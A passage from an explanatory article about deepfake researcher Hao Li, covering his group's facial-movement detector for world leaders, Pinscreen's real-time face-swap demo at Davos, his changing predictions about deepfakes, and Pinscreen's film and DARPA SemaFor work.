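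The number for each pair is a Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For measurements x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Suppose a politician's upper lip rises through four frames (a real clip has 300), with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the mouth measures 50, 52, 51 and 55 millimeters across. The averages are 2.5 and 52. The numerator is 7 and the denominator is √(5 × 14), or about 8.37, so the correlation r is 0.84. If an impersonator's lip rises the same way but the mouth goes through the same widths in reverse order, r is −0.84, because the timing differs. The upper lip and the width of the mouth turned out to be the most useful pair.

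The classifier learns only from genuine video, so it doesn't depend on examples of the latest kind of fake. The team collected YouTube footage of Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren, ranging from 2.2 usable hours of Warren to 12.5 of Obama. They tested the classifier on video of other people and of comic impersonators, and on deepfakes. For the face swaps, they put each politician's face on that politician's impersonator. For the puppet-master fakes of Obama, they modified paGAN, an earlier system by Li and others that generates a realistic face from one picture.

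The table gives the results for Obama from *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*. Each figure is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen genuine video as more genuine than a randomly chosen video of the other kind. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Compared with the real Obama | 10-second clip | Longer segment | 10-second clip, best 29 pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
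| Comic impersonators | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Face swaps | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Lip-sync fakes | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Puppet-master fakes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

For the other four politicians, the average score on short clips ran from 0.92 for Trump to 0.98 for Warren.

These scores overstate how well the software would work in use. At a setting that let through only one lip-sync fake in 100, the version with all 190 pairs would have flagged 70 percent of the genuine Obama clips as fake. Using only the best 29 pairs greatly improved the results on lip-sync fakes, but the team chose those pairs partly by testing them on fakes, which gives up some of the advantage of learning from genuine video alone. The team also had little fake footage to test on, including only about two minutes of face-swapped Warren.

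Compressing the videos again barely changed the results. A leading pixel-based detector, which had not been trained on lip-sync fakes, did no better than guessing on them. But the new method was less accurate when real people behaved differently from usual. The team had trained the Obama model on his weekly addresses to the camera. When they tested it on interviews, in which he looked at the interviewer or paused and looked down, the score fell to 0.61. Retraining with interview footage raised it only to 0.82.

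A later paper, *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022), reused the 20 facial measurements and added measurements of gestures, such as the height of each wrist. Modeling a person this way typically takes hours of genuine footage, so it is practical for hardly anyone except a few world leaders.

Li told New that future fakes might also copy a person's movements accurately, which would defeat the method. It is hard to say how much of the method is his, though his group's clearest contribution was probably the fakes. He told New that "we developed a software based on facial tracking technology", but the tracker was OpenFace2, an existing open-source program.

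### The mirror at Davos

In January 2020, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Pinscreen set up a screen where visitors saw themselves with the face of Leonardo DiCaprio, Michelle Obama or Will Smith. The face copied their expressions live. According to Li, a neural network makes such face swaps by taking a frame of video and changing the identity while keeping the expression, pose and lighting.

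In fxguide's *Real-time “deepfakes”*, Li said the system used an ordinary webcam and ran at 25 frames a second. Deepfake programs on the internet needed days of training for each person to get good results, but this one needed no training on the visitor. Preparing each celebrity's face took tens of thousands of frames. The system could handle colored lights and large turns of the head, though thick-framed glasses could cause problems.

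Outsiders could try this demonstration, which matters because USC found that Li had falsified the 2017 one. A reporter for the BBC's *Deepfakes* saw their own face replaced in turn by those of DiCaprio, Theresa May and the footballer Lionel Messi. Pinscreen could prepare May's face in advance, but not the expressions a visiting journalist would make. The reporter found the effect "more comical than sinister", though good enough to confuse some viewers.

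USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Pinscreen’s Real-Time Deepfake Demo* (2020) presented the installation as a way to raise awareness of the danger of deepfakes, and Li told fxguide that the best way to do this was to let world leaders play with the technology. The installation was also good advertising for Pinscreen, which was developing its face synthesis mainly for virtual assistants and fashion avatars. Li mentioned that some visitors were interested in commercial uses.

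### "Perfectly real" in six months

Li made his best-known forecasts about deepfakes within a few weeks in 2019. On September 18, he told a conference that deepfakes would be perfect in two to three years, with "no way to tell if it's real or not", according to MIT Technology Review's *The world's top deepfake artist*. Two days later, he told the broadcaster CNBC that "perfectly real" fakes were six to 12 months away. When CNBC asked about the change, he said that recent developments had made him "recalibrate", Business Insider reported. He cited Zao, a Chinese app that could put a user's face into film scenes from a single photograph.

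Zao doesn't explain the change well, because it had come out on August 30 and Li had already talked about how much it surprised him in his September 18 speech. In October he gave New a third forecast, saying he "wouldn't be surprised" if people could consistently make completely convincing deepfakes within a year or two.

Live deepfakes were still poor at the time. At the September conference, Li's software turned the magazine's editor into Vladimir Putin for a mock interview, and Axios' *Bogus Putin interview reveals a real deepfake threat* (2019) judged it much less convincing than the usual prerecorded clips. At Davos four months later, Li also showed the BBC reporter an unreleased, prerecorded fake of a world leader giving a speech, which the reporter could not tell from a real video.

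In October 2021, Li presented a high-definition fake of Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, at a defense conference in Singapore. He told the broadcaster CNA, in *Deep dive into deepfakes* (2021), that the previous year's best detectors had found nothing wrong in any frame. This is Li's own account of a test on his own fake, but if it is accurate, the six-to-12-month forecast was roughly right about what a skilled team could do with one video.

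Li told New that ordinary users would soon be able to make deepfake videos "without much effort", but this prediction was too early. Two years later, he told CNA that it was "still difficult" for an average person to make a really good one.

By 2025 most viewers could not tell a deepfake video from a real one, as Li had predicted for 2020. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency found that only one person in four could, according to Techgoondu's *AI deepfakes are being weaponised and people are not ready* (2025). Deepfakes have also become easy to make. Scientific American's interview with Farid, *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, describes convincing imitations that people can produce quickly, cheaply and on demand.

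Li had also made a much stronger prediction in WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019), that even "the best possible algorithm" would not be able to detect a perfect fake. The Singapore result can't confirm this, because it concerns people, not software. In The Star's *Artificially intelligent* (December 2025), an academic said that good deepfakes fool someone scrolling on a phone but still show glitches on a larger screen. Fakes with visible glitches are not perfect, so software should be able to detect them too.

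Forensics researchers are still working on detection. *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (Barrington, 2026) presents 100 hours of real and fake video for developing detectors, with fakes from three face-swap generators, four lip-sync generators and three that produce whole avatars. Li gave conflicting predictions about detection in *An interview with Hao Li* (Vitagliano, 2021). He said that detection technology "will catch up eventually", but later in the interview said that generated content would soon be impossible to detect.

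### What Li fears, and why he keeps building

Li warned the BBC that people can dismiss genuine footage as fake. In 2018 João Doria, a Brazilian politician, said that a video apparently showing him at an orgy was a deepfake, and nobody has conclusively proved otherwise. Li thought election disinformation was a greater threat, especially in countries where fewer people are used to digital media. There, he said, "you could even spread stuff that got people killed." In Singapore he also warned of fake doctors who spread misinformation about vaccines and impostors who steal defense secrets.

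This list is mostly political, but the great majority of early deepfakes put famous people's faces into pornography. Li mentioned this in his Singapore talk, though he rarely makes it his main subject. Adam Dodge, who runs an organization that opposes technology-enabled abuse, complained to Threatpost in 2019 that this harm was "getting lost in the conversation".

Li has also changed his emphasis from one interview to the next. "I don't even think that deepfakes are the real threat," he told WBUR in October 2019, because people can spread disinformation without them. Three months later he told the BBC that the technology was scary. Giorgio Patrini, director of the security firm Deeptrace, thought the panic was overblown, since a faker must also copy a politician's voice and invent something plausible for them to say. Li said in 2021 that a faker might also need to break into a trusted person's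 account, because social media has some fact-checking.

His proposals have been more consistent. He wants the public to know what the technology can do and social media companies to flag suspicious videos automatically before they spread. He also wants laws against illegal uses. He compares deepfakes to spam, which nobody has eliminated, but filters catch most of it and most people have learned to distrust it.

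Li also told Threatpost that the real problem is "detecting the intention" of a video, since many altered videos are harmless. That is a sensible concern, but intention may be harder to detect than alteration. In Singapore he played a well-known fake in which Obama insults Trump and then warns viewers about deepfakes. Without the warning, almost the same video would be disinformation. To detect the difference in intention, software would need information about who posted the video and what they wanted viewers to believe.

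Sam Gregory, director of the human rights group Witness, objected to the research itself. He told MIT Technology Review that Li and others were "basically trying to make one-image, mobile, and real-time deepfakes", which would put them within reach of many more people. The Davos system ran in real time, but it still needed a large collection of footage for each celebrity and the latest graphics processors.

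Li sees no contradiction in building such systems and warning about them. He told Vitagliano that if he and his colleagues stopped, "someone else will use them anyway", and that researchers should educate the public to "inoculate" it. His first point has some support, since Zao and several open-source face-swapping programs appeared without him. But his own work may still have made a difference. He was one of the best people in the field, and a live face swap in 2020 was beyond what most others could do.

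The inoculation argument is weaker, because people had been hearing about deepfakes for years by the time of the Singapore survey, and three in four still couldn't spot one. They may have become more careful about what they believed, but the more people know about deepfakes, the easier it is for a politician to call a real video fake, which was the first danger Li listed.

A simpler reason for Li to continue is that the same technology makes avatars. He told New that deepfakes were "mostly a side project" to create awareness, and that Pinscreen's goal was a platform for digitizing people. He told the BBC that the company would sell its software only to businesses.

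### Pinscreen in film

Film studios were among those businesses. When Li worked on the digital Paul Walker in 2014, the effects team used no advanced AI. He told CNA that with deepfake tools they wouldn't have needed to spend "billions of dollars" on the effect. That figure must be an exaggeration, since the film took $1.5 billion at the box office, but the tools could still save money. A face-swap network learns an actor's appearance from existing footage, so artists may not have to build and light a complete 3D head for every shot.

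By 2021 Pinscreen was working with studios on AI effects in 4K resolution, mainly for faces. Li didn't expect neural networks to replace ordinary computer graphics soon. He described to Vitagliano hybrid systems in which artists keep full control and the network makes the picture look real immediately, which is the hardest part to achieve by hand.

Lip synchronization, another of Pinscreen's film techniques, is useful for dubbing. A voice actor records the dialogue in a new language, and software changes the original actor's mouth to match, leaving the rest of the performance unchanged. The lip-sync fakes in the Obama tests used the same technique for a different purpose. Those tests also suggest that it is difficult to do well because the new mouth movements have to fit a face that is still acting the original words.

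The World Economic Forum's biography of Li lists three productions that used Pinscreen's technology: the Netflix film *Slumberland*, the television series *Fallout*, and *The Wizard of Oz at Sphere*, a 2025 version of the 1939 film for a giant wraparound screen in Las Vegas. It mentions face replacement, making actors look younger, facial reenactment and lip synchronization, but doesn't match them to particular productions or scenes. It also gets Li's post at USC ICT wrong, so it is weak evidence of how much Pinscreen contributed.

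Li still presents the technology's risks and uses together. The program for his May 2024 talk at a United Nations event, AI for Good's *Distorting or enhancing realities using Generative AI* (2024), listed examples of real-world threats alongside Pinscreen's work for Hollywood.

### SemaFor

Pinscreen also did some of its detection research through SemaFor, short for "semantic forensics", the DARPA program that followed MediFor. Li told CNA that the aim was to identify whether someone had manipulated a video and was using it maliciously, which is close to his idea of detecting intention. He imagined pressing a button during a call and getting a warning that something was wrong with the other person's lighting or mouth. The program also covered still images that could support a false story.

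*Securing the Future of GenAI*, a 2024 paper on AI policy and technology, calls models of individual people's movements an especially promising result of the two DARPA programs. Li and Farid's group published this approach in 2019. The 2024 paper says each model needs about an hour of genuine video of the person, and recommends the models for prominent people whom fakers are likely to target. The models still needed to work from more camera angles and to take account of gestures, posture and speech.
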